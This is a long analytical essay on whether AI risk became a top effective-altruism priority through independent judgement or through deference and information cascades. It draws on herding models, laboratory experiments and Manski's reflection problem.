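# Evidence or cascade: how AI risk became a top priority in effective altruism

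## The movement, the shift and why its cause matters

Effective altruism is a research field and social movement whose members try to find the best ways of doing good and act on them, mostly by giving money or choosing careers. It took shape in Oxford, and its name dates from 2011. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much of the early work. In one influential paper, Ord compared programmes for improving health in poor countries. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024) recounts that the programmes differed in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who did not compare them could easily lose 99% of the benefit.

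Members apply the same reasoning to whole problems through cause prioritisation, which means comparing problems to decide where additional money or working hours should go. Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest funder, uses three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how much philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much good extra money would do). The resulting causes vary widely. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* mentions people alive today, future generations, animals and the growth of the movement itself.

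AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It includes AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as systems that escape human control. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish the people who work on it from those in the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which focuses on issues such as bias, transparency and unequal power.

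Measurement helps far less with AI risk than with most other causes. A funder who fights lead poisoning can check lead levels in people's blood. For a goal such as lowering the chance of a catastrophe from bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less illuminating, and its staff rely more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. AI risk is hard to measure for the same reason. An extinction would be unique and irreversible, as Campos and Schiff point out, so funders have few or no past cases to show them what works. When people can't check a judgement against results, they rely more on those whose judgement they trust, and a mistake by those few people can last a long time.

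### The organisations and the shift

Five organisations recur in the history. GiveWell evaluates charities, chiefly in global health, and recommends those with the strongest evidence. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, advises very large donors and makes grants with their money. It has helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, give more than $4 billion. 80,000 Hours offers research and advice to people who want their careers to do good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, and it turned to the dangers in 2005. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in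 2005, and it studied large questions about humanity's prospects until it closed in 2024. AI became one of its main subjects around 2009, when a chapter of a book Bostrom was writing began to grow into the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014).

These five organisations have never been independent of one another, so an outsider who sees several of them agree cannot count each one as separate evidence. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, but according to GiveWell (2017) Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's. Campos and Schiff say Open Philanthropy's money helped to sustain MIRI and FHI, and they trace *Superintelligence* in part to more than a decade of mailing-list conversations between Bostrom and members of MIRI. Sandberg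 writes that effective altruists took up FHI's concern with existential risk, and that FHI's researchers took a way of choosing topics from effective altruism.

Around 2012, AI risk was a minority concern in effective altruism, which was best known for its work on global poverty. By 2024 it was a joint top priority among members and a leading one among funders and advisers. 80,000 Hours has ranked it as the most pressing problem since 2016. Open Philanthropy had made $330 million of grants in the field by 2023 under Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier criticised MIRI's case.

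The change affects every other cause. In 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the staff announced that they would put their proactive effort into AGI and do little or no research on careers in unrelated areas, and they accepted that those areas would become more neglected. They called the decision a bet that might not pay off. It rests partly on a forecast that they have softened. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030, but the staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. William MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) describes a movement "at a crossroads", in which some people want a return to global health and animal welfare and others expect effective altruism to fade as a separate AI safety movement rises.

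The shift may have happened because many people weighed the evidence separately and came to similar conclusions, or because a few did and most of the others followed them.

### Deference and independent impressions

To defer is to move one's belief toward another person's because that person holds it. Deference can be partial, as in one of Cotton-Barratt's everyday examples in *Deferring* (2022), where someone notices that many clever people take AI risk seriously: "it sounds batshit to me, but I guess I'll look into it more".

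Learning an argument from someone is different from deferring to them. A reader who finds *Superintelligence* convincing, and would have found the same pages convincing from an unknown author, has not deferred to Bostrom. A small number of writers supplied most of the early arguments about AI risk, but their influence alone does not show that their readers deferred to them.

Effective altruists distinguish independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. The EA Forum's *Independent impression*, an encyclopaedia entry on the movement's main discussion site, defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deference to what others believe. An all-things-considered belief also takes others' views into account. *EA Concepts*, a draft entry for a list of the movement's key ideas, gives an example with two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max. From his own reading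 of the signs, Max puts the chance of rain at 80%. Aaron then tells Max that his own impression is 60%. Max averages the two, so his all-things-considered belief is 70%, while his independent impression is still 80%.

When Aaron asks what Max thinks, Max can give his original 80% or his updated 70%. If he says 80%, Aaron also averages to 70%, and both friends have used all the evidence. If he says 70%, Aaron averages that with his own 60% and stops at 65%. Half of what he heard from Max was his own opinion, so his final figure gives his own impression three quarters of the weight and Max's one quarter, although the two are equally good forecasters. In a community of thousands, where people mostly hear each other's updated views, nobody can easily work out how much of the common opinion comes from counting the same impressions more than once.

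The people closest to AI risk saw this problem early. Yudkowsky suggested the term "independent impression", which came out of a discussion on Overcoming Bias, a blog that began at FHI in 2006. But a reader commented under *EA Concepts* that people widely agreed with the principle and rarely acted on it, and the entry's author replied that this was true.

Cotton-Barratt also distinguishes deferring about what is true from deferring to authority. An employee may work on AI risk because the employer has chosen it, without believing that it is the most important problem. But Cotton-Barratt warns that people slide easily from a working assumption to a belief. He notes that senior people like to find that others have independently reached similar views, since they take it as a sign of good judgement. This gives junior people a reason to present borrowed views as their own. So when someone says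 they thought the question through for themselves, that is useful but far from conclusive evidence about how the belief spread.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose that 1,000 people accept a claim. Their agreement is strong evidence for an outsider if each of them checked the claim separately, but if only five checked it and the other 995 followed them, it is little more evidence than the agreement of five people.

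As a rough calculation, suppose each person who checks a claim has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, whether the claim is true or false. A single "yes" is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If five independent checkers all say yes, the factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which should move an outsider from even odds to a probability of about 88%. If twenty agree independently, the factor is more than 3,000. Followers who would have repeated whatever the five said add no evidence (a factor of 1), however many of them there are. Real followers probably add a little, because they chose whom to follow and some would have rejected an obvious mistake.

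Independence also comes in degrees. People who never defer to anyone may still have read the same book and picked up the same errors from it. If *n* people each estimate some quantity, with errors of the same typical size and a correlation of *ρ* between any two people's errors, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) fully independent estimates. For 1,000 people and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is just under five. An outsider can therefore learn about as much from five people working independently as from a large group of careful readers who have all read the same things.

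Members' original views also matter. In *Ingroup deference* (2023), the economist Philip Trammell asks how far someone who knows the movement well should trust its unusual beliefs. If members started with ordinary views and changed them after doing their own research, he argues, that person has reason to move toward the members' views. If members held unusual views from the outset, the person should instead move toward the opinions of people outside the movement.

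Trammell works through a small model. Half of a population are sceptics, who start by giving some event a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. One person does some research, which has a 1/10 chance of justifying an increase of 1/6, a 1/10 chance of justifying an equal decrease, and otherwise turns up nothing. This researcher then announces a probability of 1/2. The researcher is either a sceptic who found evidence for the event or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. How far listeners should move depends on what they know about the researcher's starting point. People who don't know it should raise their own probability by only 1/9 of 1/6, which is 1/54. A sceptic who knows that the researcher also began as a sceptic should go from 1/3 to 1/2, while one who knows that the researcher began as an enthusiast should not move at all.

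The early history of AI risk does not fall clearly on either side of this line. Sandberg acknowledges that FHI was somewhat unusual in its early days because it thought AI could become transformative fairly soon, which looks like a difference in starting point. MIRI's founders also expected a great deal from AI from the beginning, but they first hoped to hasten it, so their later focus on its dangers was a change of mind. Many more people joined later, and they are a separate case.

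### Truth, reasonableness and evidence

Arguments about AI risk in effective altruism often confuse three questions, even though answering one doesn't settle the others: whether the belief is true, whether each person who holds it is reasonable, and how much their agreement proves.

Whether AI risk is large depends on AI and on what people do with it, not on how belief in the risk spread. An information cascade, in which people rationally act alike whatever their private evidence suggests, can arrive at the truth, since if the five were right, so are the 995. Independent thinkers can all be wrong, for instance because they all lack the same fact. Showing that most members copied their view therefore doesn't show that the view is mistaken. Nor does evidence that a view was right show how people came to hold it. Sandberg thinks the rapid progress of machine learning in the 2010s and 2020s vindicated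 FHI's early interest in AI to some extent. Perhaps it did, but progress in 2023 doesn't show whether the people who agreed with FHI in 2016 had examined the arguments or taken them on trust.

A person can also reasonably believe a claim without having checked it. *Deference Culture in EA* gives the example of a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, with a high degree of confidence. That donor has good reason to accept GiveWell's recommendations on malaria, but less reason to accept how GiveWell trades higher incomes against lives saved, because GiveWell is far less confident about that. Choosing between causes looks more like the trade-off than like the malaria recommendation. Cotton-Barratt recommends that beginners defer in subjects with something like agreed measures of progress, but he expressly excludes cause prioritisation, where he is less sure what to advise. A newcomer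 who takes AI risk on trust therefore has weaker grounds than one who takes malaria nets on trust. It would still be harsh to call the newcomer unreasonable, because the people being trusted have spent years on the subject and the newcomer may have spent only a weekend on it.

Even reasonable deference makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much evidence supports a group's view. Each person who defers to a better-informed friend may well end up with a more accurate belief, but the number of believers grows while the evidence stays the same. Cotton-Barratt writes that in long chains of deference, people cannot tell how many times anyone has reached the view independently, so they do not know how much weight to give it. If those at the head of the chain change their minds, the news also takes time to reach the end. He is more comfortable with a community that openly relies on a single source,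 such as one expert report, because everyone can then see that it is doing so. If the 995 said plainly that they were relying on the five, an outsider would know to count only five opinions.

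## How cascades and herding work

In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch used a model to show that a group's evidence can stop growing even when everyone reasons perfectly and wants only to be right. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that grew out of both papers.

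### Why the third person copies the first two

In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something, such as a new medical treatment. At the start, the treatment is equally likely to work or not. Each person has one private signal, which is correct with probability *p*, greater than one half. The signals are independent given whether the treatment works. Everyone sees earlier people's choices but not their signals.

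Suppose that *p* is 0.7. Ann decides first and has only her own signal, so she adopts if it is favourable and rejects if it isn't. Bob can therefore work out Ann's signal from her choice. Say she adopted. If Bob's signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If it is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's and leaves him at even odds, so he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that Ann and Bob both adopted. She knows that Ann had a favourable signal, but Bob's choice is weaker evidence because he may have tossed the coin. After Ann's adoption, Bob adopts 85% of the time if the treatment works and 65% of the time if it doesn't. Together, the two adoptions put the odds that the treatment works at (0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65), or about 3.05 to 1, a probability of about 75%. If Carol's own signal is unfavourable, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, or 57%, so she should still adopt despite her own evidence.

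Carol adopts the treatment regardless of her signal, so Dan learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision she did and also adopts, as does everyone after him, in what is called an information cascade. An outsider who sees a thousand people adopt should still be only 75% confident in the treatment, the same as after the first two.

If Ann and Bob choose differently, their signals must have been opposite, and Carol chooses as though she were first. A cascade begins as soon as one option is two choices ahead. Even when each signal is barely better than a guess, there is a 75% chance that the first two choices start a cascade, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is about one in a thousand.

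### How often the crowd is right

The chance that the crowd settles on the right answer follows from the first two choices. Suppose that the treatment works. Ann and Bob both adopt with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2, and both reject with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Otherwise their signals cancel and the next two people are in the same position. The probability of a correct cascade is therefore the first figure divided by the sum of the two:

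P(correct cascade) = *p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

At *p* = 0.7 this comes to 0.753. A person who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so watching the whole crowd adds only about five percentage points. If the same people shared their signals instead of only their choices, the majority of a hundred signals would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Most of the crowd's evidence stays private when people see only choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that, whatever the quality of the signals, people who see only choices get less than half the improvement they would get from sharing signals.

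The exact figure depends on what Bob does when the evidence is evenly balanced. If he followed his own signal instead of tossing a coin, two adoptions would always mean two favourable signals, and the crowd would be right about 84% of the time at *p* = 0.7. Bob would do this if he slightly overrated his own judgement. His overconfidence wouldn't make him more likely to be wrong, because his odds were even anyway, and it would help everyone who chose after him.

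The outcome also depends heavily on luck in the order of signals. If the first two people have favourable signals and the next two have unfavourable ones, everyone adopts, but if the same four signals arrive in the opposite order, everyone rejects. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of kidney transplants in which patients turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. They also cite an experiment in which researchers ran several separate online music markets with the same songs and let people see what others had downloaded. The popularity rankings in the different markets had little in common.

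Putting a slightly better-informed person first can make the crowd less accurate. Suppose Ann is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. If Bob's signal conflicts with her choice, he no longer has a reason to toss a coin. He follows her because her signal is slightly more reliable, and everyone else does the same. The whole crowd then depends on Ann's signal and is right 71% of the time, down from 75%. At these numbers, Ann would have to be right more than 75% of the time before the others gained from hearing her first. If she went second, her small advantage would not start a cascade by itself. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones. Some courts in the US Navy still vote in a similar order.

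### Why cascades break easily

Everyone in a cascade knows that it rests on little evidence, so a small piece of news can end it. Suppose a thousand people have adopted the treatment, and someone publishes one unfavourable signal of the same quality as everyone else's. The odds drop from 3.05 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. The next person who also has an unfavourable signal will reject, and people's choices become informative again. The number of adopters makes no difference, because 998 of the thousand added nothing to the evidence. Someone with much better evidence than the others can also end the cascade just by choosing differently. If the right answer itself changes from time to time, no cascade is permanent, because the old evidence becomes outdated and people rely on their own signals again.

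This fragility distinguishes cascades from other kinds of conformity. A common practice can survive a good deal of contrary evidence when people punish dissenters or when each person gains by doing what the others do. In a cascade, people go along only because they think the others are probably right.

People who ignore the crowd help it discover its mistakes, even if they are wrong more often themselves. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, studied a group in which some members always announce their own signal. The others know how common such members are, but not who they are. These members disagree with the crowd more often when it is wrong than when it is right, so the number of dissenters eventually exposes a mistake. The group needs few of them. When signals are right two thirds of the time, the best policy that Peres and colleagues derive has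 about 150 among the first 1,000 people and only about 80 more among the next 9,000. Having fewer would let mistakes persist for longer, while having more would add errors by people who could have done better by listening to others.

Nobody has a selfish reason to take on this role. Carol does better by copying Ann and Bob, but Dan and everyone after him are worse off because they don't learn what her own signal was.

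### Herds without cascades

A herd forms when everyone acts alike from some point on, whatever the reason. If everyone could see all the signals, the evidence would accumulate until they all settled on the right choice, and their agreement would be excellent evidence for it. An outsider who saw only the choices could not tell this herd from a cascade that began with Ann and Bob.

A cascade can also occur without a lasting herd. People may ignore their own signals for a while and then switch together if each adoption makes the next less worthwhile, as when each new donor to a cause leaves less for others to fund.

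People can also herd while each of them still uses private evidence. The economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that cascades never form if people occasionally receive signals of unlimited strength. Someone will eventually have evidence strong enough to break with a mistaken majority, later people will understand why, and in the end everyone will make the right choice. When nobody breaks with the majority, that is slight evidence that the majority is right, because it suggests that nobody has yet found overwhelming evidence against it.

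This may offer little comfort in practice. Learning of this kind can be so slow that an observer could not tell it from a complete halt, and no amount of data can show whether extremely rare and powerful signals exist at all. Such learning also depends on people continuing to look for evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if finding a signal takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop looking and rely on those who went before.

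To tell a herd from a cascade, one has to know what people would have done with different evidence. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore elicited their subjects' beliefs as well as their choices. The subjects had only a few possible actions, but their signals could take any value within a range. A subject who follows the majority is in a herd but not a cascade if her belief shows that a strong enough signal would have changed her choice. Researchers rarely have a record of both beliefs and choices outside a laboratory.

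### Choices and stated probabilities

Cascades depend on choices that conceal most of what people think. Carol adopts at 57% and would also adopt at 99%, so others can't tell from her choice how confident she is. If people announced probabilities instead, Ann would say 70% or 30%, depending on her signal. After hearing 70%, Bob would say 84% if his signal was favourable and 50% if it wasn't. Every announcement would reveal the speaker's signal, and the latest would reflect all the evidence so far. Cascades usually don't form when people can report finely graded beliefs and are understood correctly.

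How finely graded the reports must be depends on the strength of each person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who must choose from a list of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and whose loss is the square of their error. With *p* = 0.7 and only 0, ½ and 1 to choose from, Ann picks ½ whatever her signal is, because her loss is then ¼ for certain, while choosing the end her signal favours gives an average loss of 0.3. Her answer reveals nothing about her signal, so everyone after her also picks ½. With five numbers instead of three, the typical error of the eventual consensus drops from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

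When signals are as weak as *p* = 0.51, a choice of 49 numbers works no better than a choice of three. The 49 numbers are about two percentage points apart, but one signal moves a person's estimate by only one point, so everyone keeps choosing the middle number.

One exception is Banerjee's model, in which people can choose any number but only the exactly correct one earns a reward. Copying someone who may have found that number is better than moving slightly toward one's own evidence, so mistaken cascades still occur.

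The pure cascade model fits yes-or-no choices, such as whether to take a job in AI safety, better than it fits stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Someone who says "12%" reveals more about their private evidence than someone who changes careers, although rounding to a figure already in circulation reduces how much they reveal.

Rational cascades are also a poor explanation for great confidence in something false. Eyster and Rabin (2010) prove a limit that holds however people get their information. If a claim starts at even odds and is false, the chance that a rational person has confidence of *q* or more in it at a given moment is at most (1 − *q*)/*q*. For 99% confidence, that is one in 99, so frequent, confident error requires mistakes in reasoning. The crowd that followed Ann and Bob stays within the limit because, although it is wrong about a quarter of the time, its members know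 that and are only 75% sure.

### Naive herding

Eyster and Rabin study a simple mistake in which people treat each earlier person's view as if it came only from that person's own evidence, and forget that earlier people were also influenced by others. If a hundred diners in a row choose the same restaurant, a careful observer counts about two signals in its favour, since the rest may have been following, while a naive observer counts a hundred. Eyster and Rabin attribute this to people failing to think it through, not to a belief that others are too foolish to learn from one another. Aaron made a small version of the same error when he averaged his own forecast with one of Max's that already incorporated it.

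The consequences are easiest to see with graded reports, where rational people would make no mistake. Each favourable signal counts as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1. The signals can be added because each +1 multiplies the odds by the same factor and each −1 divides them by it. If five people in turn receive +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1, the total is −1, so the evidence leans slightly against the claim.

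Each person should add their own signal to the latest report, which already includes all the earlier signals. Naive people instead add their signal to the sum of all the earlier reports. The last column of the table converts the naive reports into probabilities, assuming each signal is right 70% of the time.

| Person | Own signal | Correct report | Naive report | Naive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
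| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 70% |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | +2 | 84% |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 1 + 2 − 1 = +2 | 84% |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 + 2 + 2 − 1 = +4 | 97% |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 − 1 = +8 | 99.9% |

The fifth person is 99.9% sure of a claim that the evidence makes only 30% likely. The +8 breaks down into the original signals as 8 + 4 − 2 − 1 − 1. The first person's signal has counted eight times, the second person's four times, the third person's twice, and the other two once each. In general, if *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the signals, person *t* reports

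*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + 2*s*ₜ₋₂ + 4*s*ₜ₋₃ + … + 2ᵗ⁻² *s*₁

so the first signal has as much weight as all the others together. Three people in the example found evidence against the claim, and each of them left the group more confident in it or no less confident.

Good evidence that arrives later may not correct the mistake. Eyster and Rabin simulated a line of people whose signals could be of any strength, from worthless to nearly conclusive. Naive people became fully confident in the wrong answer about 11% of the time. In 11% of naive runs, the tenth person gave the truth a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of rational runs. Naive people also made up their minds sooner than rational people. Even three people who take turns for ever can mislead one another permanently, although each would certainly learn the truth from their own evidence alone.

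Naive people may be worse off for listening to others at all. If large errors are harmful enough, a person who knows nothing and always says 50% does better on average than a naive person who is certain and wrong one time in nine. Rational people, on average, are never worse off for seeing what others chose.

In March 2026 the economist Lara Sánchez Peña pointed out a gap in the proof that naive people always end up certain of one answer or the other. The proof showed that a quantity measuring how far the early signals lean is almost never exactly zero at any stage, but a sequence of non-zero numbers can still shrink towards zero. The result still holds, because Sánchez Peña (2026) closes the gap in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* by separating out the first person's signal. That signal can take any value in a continuous range and is independent of the rest, so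 the chance that it exactly offsets them in the long run is zero.

Eyster and Rabin don't present their model as a realistic description of how people reason. Someone who adds up every report in a long line will soon reach absurd totals, and most people would notice. A more plausible worry is that people allow for repetition, but not enough.

### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested both kinds of herding on students who guess for money. In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), each subject privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns. The subjects announced in turn which urn they thought was in use that period, and earned money if they were right. Rational cascades formed in most periods when early announcements leaned far enough toward one urn. Peres and colleagues note that when people departed from the rational choice, they often relied mainly or entirely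 on their own draw.

That tendency turned out to be common. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments of this kind and compared people's choices with those that would have paid best. The average person went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. When following others was the better choice, most people didn't. According to an earlier version of the study, they earned 53% of what they could have in those situations, only slightly more than Weizsäcker estimated for random choices.

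The size of this effect is disputed. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the sample in the data, even though the experimenters had told the subjects the true figures. Simulated games support the objection. When players judged the evidence correctly and made only occasional mistakes, Weizsäcker's method gave a figure of 61% for how often they chose correctly when following was best, compared with a true figure of 88%.

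Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the true figures and a slightly different collection of 13 experiments, covering 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that people followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in the original study, and earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought. People abandoned their own signal half the time when it had a 61% chance of being wrong, whereas Weizsäcker had found that this took a 68% chance. In both analyses, players gave their own evidence too much weight.

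By either estimate, a typical subject in Carol's place would stick with her own signal, because it has only a 57% chance of being wrong. Dan could then learn something from her choice. Real cascades should therefore start later and rest on more evidence than those in the model.

But these experiments could hardly detect excessive following, because in most of them the rational choice was to follow anyway. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) gave some subjects much better evidence than the people they were watching. The watched subjects had signals that were right two thirds of the time, and their sequence of guesses never revealed more than about two such signals, which together give odds of 4 to 1. The better-informed subjects had signals that were right six times out of seven, or odds of 6 to 1, so they should always have followed their own.

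But when the guesses against an onlooker's own evidence outnumbered those supporting it by four or more, the average onlooker followed the majority. These onlookers would have earned more if they had seen nobody else's guesses. With weak signals, which were right only four times in seven, onlookers made the opposite mistake and relied too much on their own evidence. About a third of people learned well from others, a third followed too readily and a third resisted too strongly.

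Follow-up experiments suggest that confusion about where other people's guesses came from is only part of the reason. March and Ziegelmeyer showed some subjects other people's actual signals, so there was nothing to infer. Subjects with good evidence still gave in to a run of contrary signals too soon. They did so even more when the guesses came from computers they knew were playing rationally. People seem to give a long run of agreement more weight than its information justifies.

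*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015) tested whether people notice that they are hearing the same evidence twice. Each of 168 students at University College London privately saw the result of 100 simulated coin tosses, given as the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each student then estimated the sum of their own number and the numbers of everyone who had moved earlier, seeing only the earlier students' estimates. The task required no knowledge of probability, and closer estimates were paid more.

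In half of the sessions, the students moved one at a time. The correct method was to add one's own number to the latest estimate, and about 75% of entries did this. Most of the wrong entries counted earlier numbers too often. In one game, several students added up all the earlier entries and pushed the total above 1,800 before later players brought it back down. Overall, the students still gained from watching each other, earning £18.25 on average instead of the £16.99 they would have earned by reporting only their own numbers.

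In the other sessions four students moved at once, and the results were much worse. Each second-round student sees all four first-round entries and adds them to her own number. A third-round student who adds up the four second-round entries has therefore counted every first-round number four times, and has to subtract the first-round total three times to correct for this. About 35% of third-round entries were right, but in the last three rounds only about 10% followed the rational rule.

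The errors then compounded. In most of these games the correct total in the final round was between 10 and 70, positive or negative, while the average entry was more than 600. In one game the first five rounds of numbers added up to −12, and the final four entries were −34, −1,654, −2,046 and −1,732. The student who entered −2,046 had applied the rational method correctly, but it gives the right answer only if everyone earlier has used it too. Over the whole game the students earned £14.93 on average, and would have earned £18.32 by ignoring one another.

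Adding up coin tosses is very different from judging an argument. Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that people might be more alert to repetition when they hear real opinions, or less alert because nothing in ordinary life lays out the sequence so clearly. The arrangement with four people at a time seems closer to most communities, where many people speak at once after listening to the same predecessors. Few people in such communities could tell which opinions share a source, let alone how many times to subtract it.

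Not every experiment finds that first movers have too much influence. March and Ziegelmeyer cite 2017 work by Angrisani, Guarino, Jehiel and Kitagawa, who asked people for their beliefs before and after they received their own signal. The answers did not fit the idea that early decisions carry undue weight. They fit better with people thinking they understood their own signal better than their predecessors had understood theirs. First movers also had no significant excess influence among the London students who moved one at a time. But among those who moved four at a time, later estimates drifted further and further in the direction indicated by the first four numbers.

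## The competing explanations and what each predicts

A hypothetical member, Maya, cared mostly about malaria in 2013 and ranked AI risk first by 2023. At least six explanations could account for a change like hers across the whole movement. They differ in what would have prevented the change.

### Six explanations

If members weighed the evidence separately, Maya studied the arguments and would have reached much the same view without knowing what anyone else thought. Other members did the same, and their sources and methods varied enough that their mistakes were largely unrelated. The arguments can still be public. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, point out that people who all see the same information can differ in how far they trust it, and that each person's assessment is then a private signal.

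In the common evidence explanation, Maya and the others also didn't defer to anyone, but they all reacted to the same few public things, such as a widely read book or a striking advance in machine learning. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, repeat the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, without copying each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and give the example of investors who all move out of shares when interest rates rise. If the public evidence was misleading, it probably misled most of the group at once.

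Under warranted deference, Maya adopted the view because a few people who knew more than she did held it, and she gave their opinions about as much weight as they deserved. If they had studied the subject and come to the opposite conclusion, she would have adopted that instead. She also knows that ten friends who rely on the same expert add very little to what the expert told her.

Herding covers both information cascades and naive herding. In both, Maya moved because others had, and they need not have known more than she did. In a cascade, she correctly reasons that their choices outweigh her own doubts, while in naive herding she mistakes every believer for a separate piece of evidence. Warranted deference and cascades can both be rational, but they differ in who holds the information. In warranted deference, the few who lead hold most of it, whereas in a cascade the followers also hold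 a good deal, which might have changed the outcome if others had seen it.

Selection can raise support for prioritizing AI risk without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, 200 of whom rank AI risk first. Over ten years, 300 members leave, including 60 of the 200, and 1,300 people join, 845 of whom already rank it first. Support has risen from 20% to 49%. But selection is never a complete explanation, because one of the other five explanations must account for how the newcomers came to their belief.

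The last explanation is that Maya came to agree because agreeing brought money, jobs and status. Bikhchandani and Sharma note that a fund manager's contract may reward imitation. Romano (2009), in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, describes a model in which managers who worry about their reputations copy one another, while traders who care only about profit bet against the crowd. Maya's agreement may still be sincere. She may take a job in AI safety for the salary, spend her days among people who find the arguments convincing, and become convinced herself.

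These explanations can easily mix. A researcher might have weighed the arguments in 2008, a donor might have deferred to that researcher in 2014, and a student might have joined in 2021 because the donor was paying for fellowships. Romano mentions partial cascades, in which some people ignore their own information while others go on learning. Researchers can estimate roughly how much of the change each explanation accounts for, in which group and in which years.

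### Speed, unanimity and confidence

A belief can take over a community in a few years, as a craze does, even if members ignore one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien describe a product whose price falls steadily and whose buyers ignore one another but differ in the most they will pay. If those limits follow a bell curve, sales start slowly, speed up and then level off. Concern about AI risk would spread in the same way if evidence built up steadily and members differed in how much of it they needed.

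Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, compared models of social learning with models in which people simply have different thresholds, and found that the typical timing of adoption fits both. The economist Peyton Young is more hopeful, arguing in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009) that each way of spreading leaves a characteristic "footprint" on the adoption curve. But in an earlier version of the paper, he cautions that this kind of analysis is "not an identification strategy" and no substitute for good data on individuals.

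A famous case from medicine shows how easily the two explanations get confused. In the 1950s James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities, and their book became a standard example of professionals adopting something because their colleagues had. Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalyzed the data on 125 of the doctors and added figures for advertising. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for two mailings a week to every doctor in the United States for a year. Once the analysis controlled for marketing, the apparent influence of colleagues disappeared. That result is disputed, since a later reanalysis with a different statistical model found that the doctors' social network did matter.

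Unanimity is no better than speed for telling the explanations apart, since a herd can form with or without a cascade. A group can also become unanimous because its dissenters leave. Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared experts' estimates with the actual outcomes and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

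If people are very confident, that counts against a purely rational cascade. But it doesn't show whether their confidence comes from good evidence or naive herding, since herding can make people just as sure.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski showed that the difficulty is more general. People in the same group tend to behave alike. They may be influencing one another, which Manski calls an endogenous effect, or they may have similar characteristics and face similar circumstances, which he calls a correlated effect. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), he compares the researcher to someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and a mirror image moving together. The image might be moving the person, the person might be moving the image, or something else might be moving both. The observer can't find out which by watching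 for longer and has to learn some optics.

A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, makes the problem concrete. Let each member's probability of an AI catastrophe be

belief = *β* × (the group's average belief) + *γ* × (the probability that the member's own evidence supports)

If everyone has the same evidence, everyone ends up with the same belief, which is *γ*/(1 − *β*) times the probability that the evidence supports. Members who ignore one another have *β* = 0 and *γ* = 1, while members who give four fifths of the weight to the group have *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.2. The ratio *γ*/(1 − *β*) is 1 in both cases, so the two groups settle on the same belief whatever the evidence is, and no amount of data on their settled beliefs could distinguish them.

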